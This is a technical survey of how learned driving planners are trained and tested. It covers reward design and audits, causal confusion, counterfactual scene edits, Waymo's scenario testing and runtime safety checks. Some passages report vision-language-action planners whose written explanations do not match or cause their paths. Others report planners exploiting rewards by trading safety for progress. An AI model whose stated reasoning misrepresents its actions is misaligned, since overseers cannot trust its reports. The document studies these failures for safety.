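Li and colleagues trained a planner called ZTRS on EPDMS without human paths as targets. It scores each of 16,384 candidate paths in every training scene and shifts probability towards the higher-scoring ones. The candidates come from clusters of recorded driving, so human habits still limit what ZTRS can do. To find out what each part of the reward contributed, the researchers trained one version on the safety terms alone, then added progress and finally comfort.

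| Reward terms | EPDMS | Progress | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 72.0 | 63.3 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 96.3 |
| Safety and progress | 82.4 | 83.8 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 97.8 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 85.3 | 84.1 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 97.0 |

Adding progress to the reward raised EPDMS by 10.4 points, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because EPDMS also counts progress. Going by the metric's weights, very roughly half of the gain came from progress and most of the rest from smoother driving, while the safety scores hardly changed. Of the three versions, the one trained with the full reward had the highest EPDMS but the lowest collision score, losing 2.2 points compared with 1.4 for the safety-only version.

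Several other teams start from an imitation-trained planner and use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The planner proposes a group of paths for each scene, a simulator scores them, and training makes the above-average paths more likely. GRPO also divides each path's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, which can change the trade-off considerably. If half the paths in a group crash and score 0 while the rest score 1, every path is one standard deviation from the average. If none crash, but half score 0.96 and half 1.00 because of a small difference in progress, every path is again one standard deviation away, so that small difference affects training as much as the crashes did. Since most proposed paths are already safe, progress can dominate training even if its weight in the score is small.

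Three teams used PDMS as the reward and got different results. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) improved safety and progress together. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gained much more progress but scored worse on collisions and time to collision. In the third experiment, by Ye and colleagues, progress rose from 81.7 to 88.8, but safety fell so far that PDMS dropped from 87.8 to 85.7 even though it was the planning reward. They explain that progress was the easiest part of the score to improve, so the planner learned it first.

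| Team and reward | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, before reward training | 98.7 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 88.5 |
| PDMS | 98.8 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 83.4 | 90.2 |
| Sun and colleagues, before reward training | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| PDMS | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
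| Ye and colleagues, PDMS ("Run") | 94.8 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Safety and endpoint reward ("Walk") | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Run, then Walk | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

Sun and colleagues' layered reward counts progress only if a path is hard-safe, meaning that it passes the collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision tests. An unsafe path scores S, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher if the path had larger margins or failed later. A hard-safe path scores 2 + 0.5·S + 0.25·EP, which is always between 2 and 2.75, so no unsafe path can outscore it. This reward produced as much progress as PDMS did, without the loss of safety.

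This result also depended on an earlier training stage, in which Sun and colleagues taught the planner to correct its own failures using the closest safe path they could find in a bank of human driving. When they skipped that stage and applied the layered reward to the original imitation-trained planner, progress reached 88.8, but the collision score fell from 98.6 to 97.8 and the time-to-collision score from 95.4 to 94.1.

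The choice of corrections also changed the trade-off, but barely changed the total score. Using the human driver's actual path as the correction, followed by the same layered reward, gave a final PDMS of 91.6 instead of 91.7. Progress was 89.0 instead of 87.2, and time to collision was 94.7 instead of 95.9.

Ye and colleagues train for progress first. In their Run stage, PDMS is the reward, and the planner learns faster but less safe paths. In the Walk stage, a path gets no reward if it hits a road user or leaves the drivable area. Other paths get their collision and drivable-area scores, plus a bonus for ending near the human driver's endpoint. The finished planner had the highest PDMS of the versions they compared and made slightly more progress than human drivers. Training on the Walk reward alone gave better safety scores but much less progress.

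The Walk reward alone does not explain that result. With the published settings, a path can end nearly 20 metres from the human's endpoint without losing any of the bonus. Progress probably stays high because training also penalises the planner for moving far from its behaviour at the end of the Run stage. The trade-off therefore depends partly on that starting behaviour.

Ye and colleagues also tried adding time to collision to the Walk reward. The safety scores improved slightly, and progress fell from 88.9 to 86.9, which is close to the human figure. They judged the term too conservative and left it out because it lowered PDMS from 91.8 to 91.2. PDMS is a research benchmark score, so its weights in effect determined how much margin the car should leave.

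### Preferences and critics

Some judgments, such as whether a car pulled out rudely, are hard to put into a formula. A developer can show people two paths for the same scene, ask which is better, and train a second network, called a reward model, to give the preferred path a higher score. The developer then trains the planner on those scores. Direct preference optimisation omits the reward model and trains the planner to make the preferred path more likely relative to the other. *DriveDPO* (2025) applies this method to end-to-end driving.

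Comparing paths with known outcomes cannot settle how much risk a planner should take. Suppose everyone ranks a safe pass round the van above waiting, and waiting above a crash. Values of 2, 1 and 0 fit that ranking, but so do 2, 1 and −1,000,000. A planner using the first set would go round whenever the chance of a crash was below 1 in 2, while one using the second would go only if it was below about 1 in a million. More comparisons of the same kind would not show which set is right. People would have to compare a guaranteed delay with a stated chance of a crash, and most people are bad at judging small probabilities. They may also approve of a dangerous pass because it happened to work.

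A network can be used to judge paths instead. Sheng and colleagues treat a path as novel when their planner's world model gives uncertain predictions of what the camera would see along it. Novel paths receive a bonus if their PDMS is above a threshold, and 0.9 worked best. They describe this condition as a safety gate, but it also requires progress, since a path that is perfect in every other respect needs more than 76% progress to pass. A new, more cautious way of driving would therefore get no bonus if it gave up a quarter of the available progress. The bonus had little effect, raising PDMS from 90.19 to 90.36.

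ZTRS also learns to predict its own safety, progress and comfort scores. When it drives, it chooses a path using a weighted average of those predictions and the probabilities it learned from the reward. Changing the weights in this average can change the trade-off after training, so they belong in the specification too.

### What a reward reveals on paper

Well before these systems, Knox, Allievi and colleagues showed in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that researchers can learn a lot about a reward without training anything. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Their simplest test compares a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the car that crashed a higher total.

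Their second test finds the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. If a crash earns A, staying parked earns B and a successful trip earns C, the break-even chance of success p satisfies B = p·C + (1 − p)·A. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does, and driving would still score at least as well as staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing game, where tolerating crashes hardly matters.

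They also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded driving habits instead of outcomes. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that explained their reward design had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and situations used for tuning.

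The rewards from 2025 and 2026 pass the first test. When there is room to move, PDMS gives 7/12 for standing still and 0 for hitting someone. The layered reward gives at least 2 for standing still safely and at most 1 for any crash. The rewards do much worse on the second test. The table shows the highest chance of failure that a planner maximising each reward would accept, assuming a failure earns nothing and every term except progress is perfect.

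| Reward | To go from 80% to full progress | To make full progress instead of standing still |
|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 1 in 12 | 5 in 12 |
| EPDMS | 1 in 16 | 5 in 16 |
| Layered reward | 1 in 55 | 1 in 11 |

Knox and colleagues' conversion turns the figure of 5 in 12 into one collision every 76 metres, assuming a successful four-second scene covers 40 metres. The trained planners drive far better than that, partly because they start from human driving and can usually tell a safe scene from a dangerous one. But the rewards would not stop a planner from taking risks that no careful driver would accept. Even the layered reward, the strictest of the three, guarantees that safe paths outscore unsafe ones only once the outcome is known, so a planner unsure of the outcome can still trade safety for progress.

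Results on the other tests are mixed. EPDMS rewards lane keeping and the Walk reward favours ending near the human's endpoint, and both of these are habits. Choosing reward terms by the PDMS they produce is a form of trial and error. Disclosure has improved, since only one of the ten papers Knox and colleagues reviewed had fully described its training problem, whereas NAVSIM's scoring code is public.

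If the collision penalty were realistic from the start of training, a planner that still crashes often would learn that the best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Run-then-Walk follows a similar order, but its final reward is still not tied to a justified level of risk.

### Auditing a reward before training

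An audit cannot guarantee what the planner will learn, as the three PDMS experiments show, and it does not replace counterfactual tests of the finished planner. It is cheap, however, and it would have caught most of the problems above. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down everything that affects the training signal. This includes the formula, its thresholds, the length of each scene, how simulated traffic behaves, the data filters, the starting planner and any rescaling such as GRPO's.
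2. Separate outcomes that people care about from habits that usually lead to them. For each habit, look for a scene where it gives the wrong answer. Lane keeping fails at the van.
3. Score pairs of paths on which people agree, such as staying parked against crashing, or waiting for a cyclist against squeezing past her. If the worse path scores higher, change the reward.
4. Calculate the collision risk that the reward would accept for several savings in time, with separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Compare these with the tolerable risk in the specification. For PDMS to accept only a one-in-a-million risk for the last fifth of progress, a collision would have to score about −83,000 instead of 0.
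5. Score the human recordings, including those that the filters removed. Where a careful driver loses points, decide whether the driver or the reward is wrong.
6. Look for ways to gain points without driving better. Examples are leaving a danger until just after the scene ends, or braking so hard that the car behind causes the collision.
7. Decide in advance how to choose between trained planners, and set a minimum for each safety score so that extra progress cannot make up for a shortfall.

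## Testing what the planner has learned to pursue

Auditing a reward shows what training favoured, but the network may have learned something else that scored equally well. A planner that waits behind a delivery van may be responding to an oncoming car, or it may be waiting because it was stationary a moment ago and stationary cars usually stay stationary for the next half second. Either planner would match most recordings of human driving, and the two would behave differently only once the road cleared.

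### Causal confusion

Causal confusion is a failure in which an imitating network learns the wrong causes for the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same human recordings. Both see the road, but only one sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road the network that sees the dashboard brakes only when the light is already on, because it has learned to treat an effect of braking as the cause.

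A typical symptom is that extra information improves the fit to human driving but makes the planner drive worse. De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in a realistic video game, which compared a planner that received only images with one that also received the car's recent path. The planner with the history predicted unseen human driving better. When it drove, it covered little more than half the distance that the images-only planner did, with 2.94 interventions compared with 1.30, and 6.49 collisions compared with 3.38. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the planner with the history also did worse on the other two driving measures.

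In the most common version, the copycat problem, the misleading cue is the car's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), which named the problem, tackles it using recordings alone. This is possible because the researchers know in advance which cue to suppress. De Haan and colleagues do not assume this knowledge. They train a network that can work from any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting versions of it drive or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human drivers looked. All of these methods need information that ordinary driving recordings do not supply, and a developer who uses one still has to test whether it worked.

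### Planners that scored well without looking

For several years, researchers compared end-to-end planners mainly on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The usual test was open-loop, meaning it compared the planner's proposed path with the recorded human path without letting the planner drive. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested AD-MLP, a small network that received no data from cameras or other sensors facing the road. Its only input was 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, speed, acceleration and route command. Its average distance from the human path was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based planner.

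In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed past positions from AD-MLP's inputs, because that information might have given it an unfair advantage, and called the resulting model Ego-MLP. They also added a measure of how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road.

| Planner | Uses cameras | Distance from human path | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
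|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | No | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Constant speed, straight ahead | No | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The blind planner did well because 73.9% of the data is straight driving, where a car's current speed predicts its position three seconds later well. The route command also revealed part of the path the planner had to predict. According to Zhai and colleagues, the command was "turn left" whenever the human's car moved more than two metres left within the next three seconds.

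This alone would only show that the test was easy. But Li and colleagues also fed VAD blank images, and the distance between its planned path and the human driver's rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, although it could no longer detect any objects. Its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the cameras had some influence. When the researchers gave VAD normal images and a false speed of zero, it planned to stay almost still, so it was relying mostly on its speed reading rather than its cameras.

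The same experiments show that a single safety metric can mislead. The nearly stationary paths had the fewest road-edge crossings of any version of VAD tested. UniAD's optional final step, which adjusts its path to avoid other road users, cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

A good open-loop score is therefore weak evidence that a planner responds to the road at all, though a bad score is more informative. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which uses more varied scenes, AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error and also drove worst, completing 1% of its closed-loop tests. NAVSIM, whose PDMS score the previous section analyzed, separates blind planners from those with sensors better than nuScenes does. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) lists a blind network at 65.6 and planners with sensors at 80.9 to 90.3. The average still conceals failures. In the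 same paper, DiffusionDrive averaged 88.1 but scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes, or about one in 19, usually because it hit something or left the road. The paper's own planner averaged only 2.2 points more but scored zero in about half as many scenes (340).

### Changing one feature of a scene

Blanking the cameras is a crude counterfactual test. In a more precise one, the tester changes only one feature of a scene and checks whether the planner responds as it should. If the tester removes the oncoming car, the planner should stop waiting and pass the van. If the tester paints the van a different colour, the planner's choice should stay the same. Both kinds of edit are necessary because a planner that reacts to every change would pass the first test, and one that ignores every change would pass the second.

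In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to dangerous situations. They defined 21 tasks, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction or a collapsed road surface, and looked for nuScenes scenes where each could plausibly occur. An image editor inserted the hazard into the camera views, and a vision-language model checked the results. Of 17,850 combinations of scene and task, 3,446 were suitable, and 3,181 of those passed the check. People inspected 168 of these and accepted 163.

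The recorded human path is no longer a valid answer once it runs through a hole in the road. Luo and colleagues instead mark a hazard region on the ground and measure how the planner's path relates to it:

- Unsafe Rate (UR) is the share of scenes in which the car's body would enter the hazard region.
- Hazard Clearance Compliance (HCC) gives a scene 0 if the car enters the region, and otherwise the clearance divided by the required clearance, up to a maximum of 1. The reported figure is the average over all scenes.
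- Hazard Proximity Response (HPR) is also 0 if the car enters the region. Otherwise it is highest when the car keeps exactly the required clearance, and falls if it passes closer or further away.
- Counterfactual Trajectory Shift (CTS) is the average distance between the paths planned with and without the hazard.

Suppose the required clearance is one metre. A path that passes at half a metre has an HCC of 0.5 and an HPR of 0.67. One that passes at three metres has an HCC of 1 and an HPR of 0.33.

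| Planner | HCC | UR | HPR | CTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 21.03% | 78.11% | 18.59% | 1.57 |
| Impromptu VLA | 19.64% | 78.92% | 18.87% | 2.20 |
| LightEMMA | 18.66% | 79.51% | 18.04% | 1.68 |
| VAD | 13.89% | 80.26% | 13.47% | 1.68 |
| AutoVLA | 10.37% | 81.93% | 11.26% | 1.97 |
| OmniDrive | 9.52% | 83.36% | 9.84% | 1.40 |
| DrivoR | 4.86% | 92.13% | 5.42% | 1.25 |

Every planner drove into the hazard region in more than 78% of scenes. ST-P3, a design from 2022, had the best HCC, at 21.03%. HCC is an average of partial marks, so this figure is not the share of tests that ST-P3 passed. ST-P3 stayed out of the region in 21.89% of scenes, and in those scenes it kept about 96% of the required clearance on average. OmniDrive stayed out in 16.64% and kept only about 57%. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most but was not the safest, so a larger change of path does not necessarily make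 a planner safer.

These results are bad, but they are weak evidence about cars on the road. All seven are research planners, tested without the separate safety functions that a deployed vehicle may carry. The test is open-loop, so a planner cannot correct its path half a second later. Each planner also inherits the speed of a human driver who had no hazard to slow down for, and the main results include no careful human driver for comparison. The scores also do not distinguish a planner that failed to detect the hazard from one that detected it and took the risk. Inserting a harmless object in the same place would help distinguish them by showing how much of the shift comes from the editing itself.

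*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models by describing a change to the scene in words, such as a green light turning red, instead of editing the picture. It then compares each model's new path with a reference path constructed for the changed scene. Some models kept their original path, some swerved wildly, and some fell back on a short, nearly stationary path. Four models came closer to the references for changed scenes than to the human paths for unchanged ones, but only because they planned short, generic paths whatever the scene. A tester who looked only at the error would have wrongly concluded that these four understood the changes.

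### Whether explanations match the causes of choices

The models that Chembu and colleagues tested also answered questions about which objects in a scene mattered. Their accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how well they predicted human paths (a correlation of −0.1). This is a reason for caution about the explanations that many recent planners offer. A vision-language-action (VLA) planner, for example, takes in images, writes text about the scene and produces a path. If it writes that it is waiting for a cyclist, a developer may not be able to rely on that sentence as a record of its objective.

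An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the planner's choice. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that a planner can choose a safe path and still give a misleading explanation. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), researchers falsified part of the text input to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. GPT-4o still described the car's situation correctly, but the path it produced followed the false text.

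Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment so far, reported in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They rewrote the explanations produced by four VLA planners, then had each planner produce a path from its altered explanation and the original images. Some edits reversed the stated decision, such as changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". Others deleted the text or replaced it with filler. Because a planner might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras.

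For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path almost five times as far as changing the text's meaning. These planners needed text to be present, but its content had little influence. Content mattered more for NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5. Rewriting its decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average, about a fifth of the 3.28-metre shift from blanking the cameras.

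Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited explanations named the direction the path took. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, no better than a coin toss. Part of that mismatch could come from the measure, since a path that nudges left on a road bending right may still end to the right. AutoVLA's explanations usually agree with its path but barely influence it, probably because the same features of the scene shape both. Agreement is therefore poor evidence that the stated reason caused the choice.

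In a further test, the researchers erased the object mentioned in an explanation. The new explanations consistently omitted it, but the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre they described. Chembu and colleagues had found that swapping Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning did not change its path, which seems to conflict with the sensitivity that Manalu and colleagues measured. But the result from Manalu and colleagues deserves more weight, because they used 349 driving events and Chembu and colleagues tested only one scene.

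Training can make a planner's explanations somewhat more faithful to how it decided. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes this faithfulness from whether the reasoning improves driving, and reports a training method that raised faithfulness by 4% over the best existing alignment method. For now, a developer should treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. If the explanation is that the car stopped for a cyclist, a tester can remove the cyclist from the scene and check whether the car proceeds.

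### From a list of dangers to a pass or fail

A counterfactual pair tests one scene, so to support a claim about an entire operational design domain, a developer needs a large, organised set of scenes and a rule for judging the results. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "the car meets a stopped van on a two-way street". A logical scenario adds ranges of values, such as a speed of 8 to 14 metres per second for an oncoming car. A concrete scenario fixes every value so a simulator can run it.

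The fullest public example is Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes it as it stood when the company was starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The testing covers situations in which someone else does something surprising and the car must react urgently. Other tests cover sensor failures and routine driving.

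To build the scenarios, engineers first list combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road features, then remove those that cannot cause a conflict or that lie outside the operational design domain. They check the list against US crash databases and against recordings of ordinary drivers, which include near misses that never reach a police report. For San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo began with its existing scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona, and looked for differences in its own driving data. Large groups of pedestrians were 50 times more common in San Francisco. Double-parked delivery trucks were also more common, so one new scenario has a person jump from the back of a truck into the car's path.

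Engineers then decide which parameters matter. If a vehicle pulls out of a driveway in front of the car, whether the road has three lanes or five makes little difference, but a parked car that hides the driveway could make a large difference. The tests vary speeds, accelerations and times to collision within ranges taken from crash and driving data.

Testing every combination is impossible, so Waymo picks representative scenarios from each part of the space. Very easy scenarios and unavoidable crashes are of little use, because the car and the reference driver would get the same result. To check the selection, engineers run several versions of the reference driver with different response times. If a slower version does not crash significantly more often in some group of scenarios, the engineers cannot use that group to tell good reactions from bad ones, so they add more scenarios.

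Each scenario runs in a closed-loop simulator, where the scene changes in response to how the car's software drives. Most of the sensor data comes from staged encounters on a test track, where drivers keep a safe distance. Engineers later change the other vehicle's position or speed to make the conflict more severe. Scenarios that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those involving light rail, use fully simulated sensor data.

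The pass rule compares the car with NIEON, the attentive human reference driver described earlier. In each group of related scenarios, the car must have no more collisions than NIEON and no more events with a high estimated risk of serious injury. The risk threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The rule also applies separately to all conflicts with vehicles and to all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so the car cannot make up for hitting more cyclists by hitting fewer cars. NIEON reacts faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with vehicles. It also has an advantage no human has, since the simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result.

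The evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of the scenarios involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The car met the rule in every group, but the results still need interpretation. In one pedestrian group, the new software had more simulated contacts than the previous release because it braked early and hard where the old software had braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo accepted the change because it judged the new behaviour more cautious and the group still met the rule.

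To check the suite's coverage, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed moments when test drivers had taken over on the road. The suite had no equivalent for 106 of them, or 25%, and 46 of these involved a vehicle leaving a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Kusano and colleagues concluded from this that the suite already covered most events, and Waymo added scenarios for the rest. But because a quarter of the reviewed conflicts were new to the suite, passing it cannot establish how the car handles situations that nobody listed.

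Myers and Saigol object to reference drivers in general. A regulator would have to build and verify one, and if a car had to match it in every scenario, developers might end up copying it. Waymo's use of groups avoids the second problem, because the car can do worse than NIEON in one scenario and better in another. Myers and Saigol prefer to combine strict rules, where a single violation fails the system, with limits on how often harm may occur. Suppose a car meets a stopped van once every two hours, and one encounter in 100,000 ends in a serious injury. That is one serious injury per 200,000 hours, which a regulator can compare with a tolerable rate.

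### Finding where the planner switches from waiting to going

A test suite containing only hazards favours a car that never moves. In ExceptionDrive, a stationary car would get full marks for clearance whenever the hazard was far enough away to begin with. Waymo's collision count excludes impacts while the car is stationary, and its method does not estimate the risk that an emergency stop creates for the traffic behind. These choices are reasonable for a test of emergency reactions, but the developer also needs scenarios in which waiting is the wrong response. Myers and Saigol include considerate behaviour among their criteria. If a car disrupts traffic or confuses other drivers, they give it a severity score to be judged over many tests instead of failing it automatically, because such behaviour may occasionally be acceptable in return for other benefits.

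The van gives a simple way to test both sides. The tester varies the gap, which is the time before the car and the next oncoming car would meet, and the delay, which is how long the car would have to wait for another chance. Adding oncoming cars behind the gap lengthens the delay, but the planner's cameras must be able to pick them up. With both cars at 10 m/s, the safe-distance formula required about 120 metres of clear road, which is a gap of six seconds. Suppose the specification requires the car to wait if the gap is under six seconds and to go if it is 12 seconds, and allows either in between. The table gives invented results for one planner, as the number of runs out of 20 in which it went.

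| Gap | 5 s delay | 20 s delay | 60 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 s | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 6 s | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 7 s | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| 8 s | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 s | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The switching point is the gap at which the planner goes half the time. It is 7 seconds when the delay is short, 6 seconds when the delay is 20 seconds, and about 4.9 seconds when the delay is a minute. This planner breaks the specification mainly when it faces a long wait, which a test with a single delay could easily miss. The bottom row shows that it doesn't stop needlessly. A planner that never moved would pass the first two rows but fail the last.

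The switching points also show roughly how the planner weighs collision risk against delay. Suppose separate simulations put the chance of a collision at 1 in 10,000 for a gap of 4.9 seconds and 1 in a million for a gap of seven seconds. At the first switching point, the planner treats a collision as equal to 60 × 10,000 seconds of delay, or about a week. At the second, it treats a collision as equal to 5 × 1,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days. The planner therefore accepts roughly eight times as much risk per second saved when the wait is long, so a single collision weight can't describe its behavior.

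That reading holds only if the planner's estimate of the risks matched the tester's. The planner may instead have misestimated the gap when more cars were in view. To check, the tester can keep the extra cars but park them at the kerb, where they cause no delay. If the switching point still moves, the cause is the presence of the cars rather than the delay. Repeating the grid at dusk shows how far the result depends on visibility. Changing the van's colour should have no effect.

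Twenty runs per cell locate the switch only roughly. If the car goes in 11 of 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, so it makes sense to add runs near the switching point. The cells where the car must wait need far more runs. Twenty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

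### How a test suite can mislead

All of this depends on the simulator, which Waymo checks by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with the real car or ahead of it. Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with unchanged software, and the collision results for a group of scenarios rarely changed by more than 1.5% of the scenarios in that group.

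This is good evidence for the encounters it covers, but the track tests can only use soft targets such as dummy pedestrians and cyclists. If the simulated car runs ahead of the real one, the error is cautious only when the danger lies in front. When passing a van, the simulated car would leave the oncoming lane sooner than the real one, making the pass look safer than it is. A developer therefore has to validate the simulator for each kind of decision. UN guidelines on testing include an approach to this.

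Simulated road users are harder to validate than the car. Simulated oncoming drivers who always brake are as misleading in a test as they are in training. Drivers replayed from a recording don't react to the car, so they will drive into it where a human would have slowed down. A tester can run each scenario with drivers who yield, hesitate or speed up, in proportions taken from real traffic. But those proportions come from how people respond to human drivers, and they may change once people learn that automated cars give way.

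Serious conflicts are also rare, so random sampling wastes most runs. The usual remedy is to test hard cases more often than they occur, then weight the results by their real frequency. Suppose very short gaps make up 0.1% of real encounters with vans, and the planner crashes in 10 of 1,000 simulated short-gap encounters. Short gaps then contribute a risk of 1% × 0.1%, or 1 crash in 100,000 encounters with vans. If short gaps are really three times as common, that risk is three times as high. Waymo's suite has no such frequencies for its scenarios, so it can be used to compare the car with NIEON but not to predict a crash rate.

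Finally, a developer can overfit to the suite. Kusano and colleagues defend a fixed set of scenarios because it allows a fair comparison between releases, and engineers can also use it to try out individual changes. But repeated use makes a good score less meaningful. Suppose 20 versions of a planner each fail 1% of the time, and each runs the same 300 scenarios. If their failures are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one version gets a perfect score, and the developer may well release that one. Keeping some scenarios hidden until the final evaluation helps, but the hidden set becomes a little less independent each time the developer acts on a result from it. Fresh scenarios avoid this but make releases harder to compare.

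## Checking the planner's choices while it drives

No test suite covers everything a planner will meet on the road, so many developers put a runtime check between the planner and the controls. This separate on-board function accepts, alters or rejects each path the planner proposes. It is attractive for a learned planner because engineers can explicitly state the limits it enforces.

### From a proposed path to an executed one

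The planner proposes a new path several times a second, usually as a list of positions and speeds. The check receives this path along with the car's position and speed, a description of the drivable road, and the predicted movements of other road users.

The check can first test whether the car is physically able to follow the path. Turning with a 12-metre radius at 10 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of about 8 m/s², which tyres can't provide on a wet road. To test for collisions, the check moves the car's outline along the path in small time steps and compares its position with the expected positions of other road users. A formula such as RSS might set the required margin. Guan and colleagues also mention limits on speed, route and drivable area, and rules for traffic lights and stop signs.

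Some monitors compare the planner's outputs with each other. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes one that tests whether a planner's path matches the manoeuvre in its written reasoning. A mismatch is a reason for caution, but a match is only weak evidence that the path is safe. This monitor would not flag a planner that writes "pull out now" and then pulls out in front of a cyclist.

A patent application from the robotaxi company Zoox, *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (2022), describes a main system that sends two paths to be checked, a preferred one and a contingent one that, for example, slows the car down. The check tests whether a path would lead to a collision, whether it is consistent with the car's current or previous position, and whether the car can perform the manoeuvre. If the preferred path fails, the car already has the contingent one available.

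When the car is about to pass the delivery van, the check has to cover more than the next second. Before the car crosses the centre line, it can safely wait behind the van. Once it is halfway past, braking would leave it stopped in front of oncoming traffic, and finishing the pass may be safer. The check must therefore confirm, before the car crosses the line, that the car can either complete the pass or get back into its lane.

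### Fallbacks and remote assistance

The mildest response to a rejection is to try another of the planner's paths. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a research system tested in simulation, the car follows the planner's highest-ranked path that passes the check. If none passes, a vision-language model picks a manoeuvre such as braking, creeping forward, going round or reversing. The same check tests the resulting path, and the model can use the reason for a rejection to revise its choice. Choosing a manoeuvre this way takes seconds, so it suits a stuck car better than one about to hit something. If no manoeuvre passes, the car stops.

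Many simpler designs go straight to braking. This reduces the risk ahead, but Guan and colleagues warn that frequent emergency braking can cause rear-end collisions. After stopping safely, a driverless car may be unable to continue, and it can then request advice from a person.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote assistants do not watch the cars continuously. The car sends a request, an assistant answers, and the driving system can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 10 m/s, a car travels three to five metres during the round-trip delay, and it travels further while the assistant works out what is happening. Remote assistance therefore can't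 replace emergency braking, though it can help a car that is waiting behind a van.

Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. What the car does with their advice matters more to the planner's trade-off than their job title. If an assistant confirms that the oncoming lane is clear, the car may accept a pass it would otherwise have refused. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told US Senator Ed Markey that its trucks act on suggestions only if they can find a safe way to do so. This protects against advice that would cause a collision the truck can detect, but it helps less when the advice is wrong about a traffic rule or something the sensors missed. An assistant's error at a school bus, discussed later, shows that this risk is real. According to The Next Web (2026), Zoox includes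 mistakes by its remote staff in its overall risk estimate, which seems the right approach.

### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

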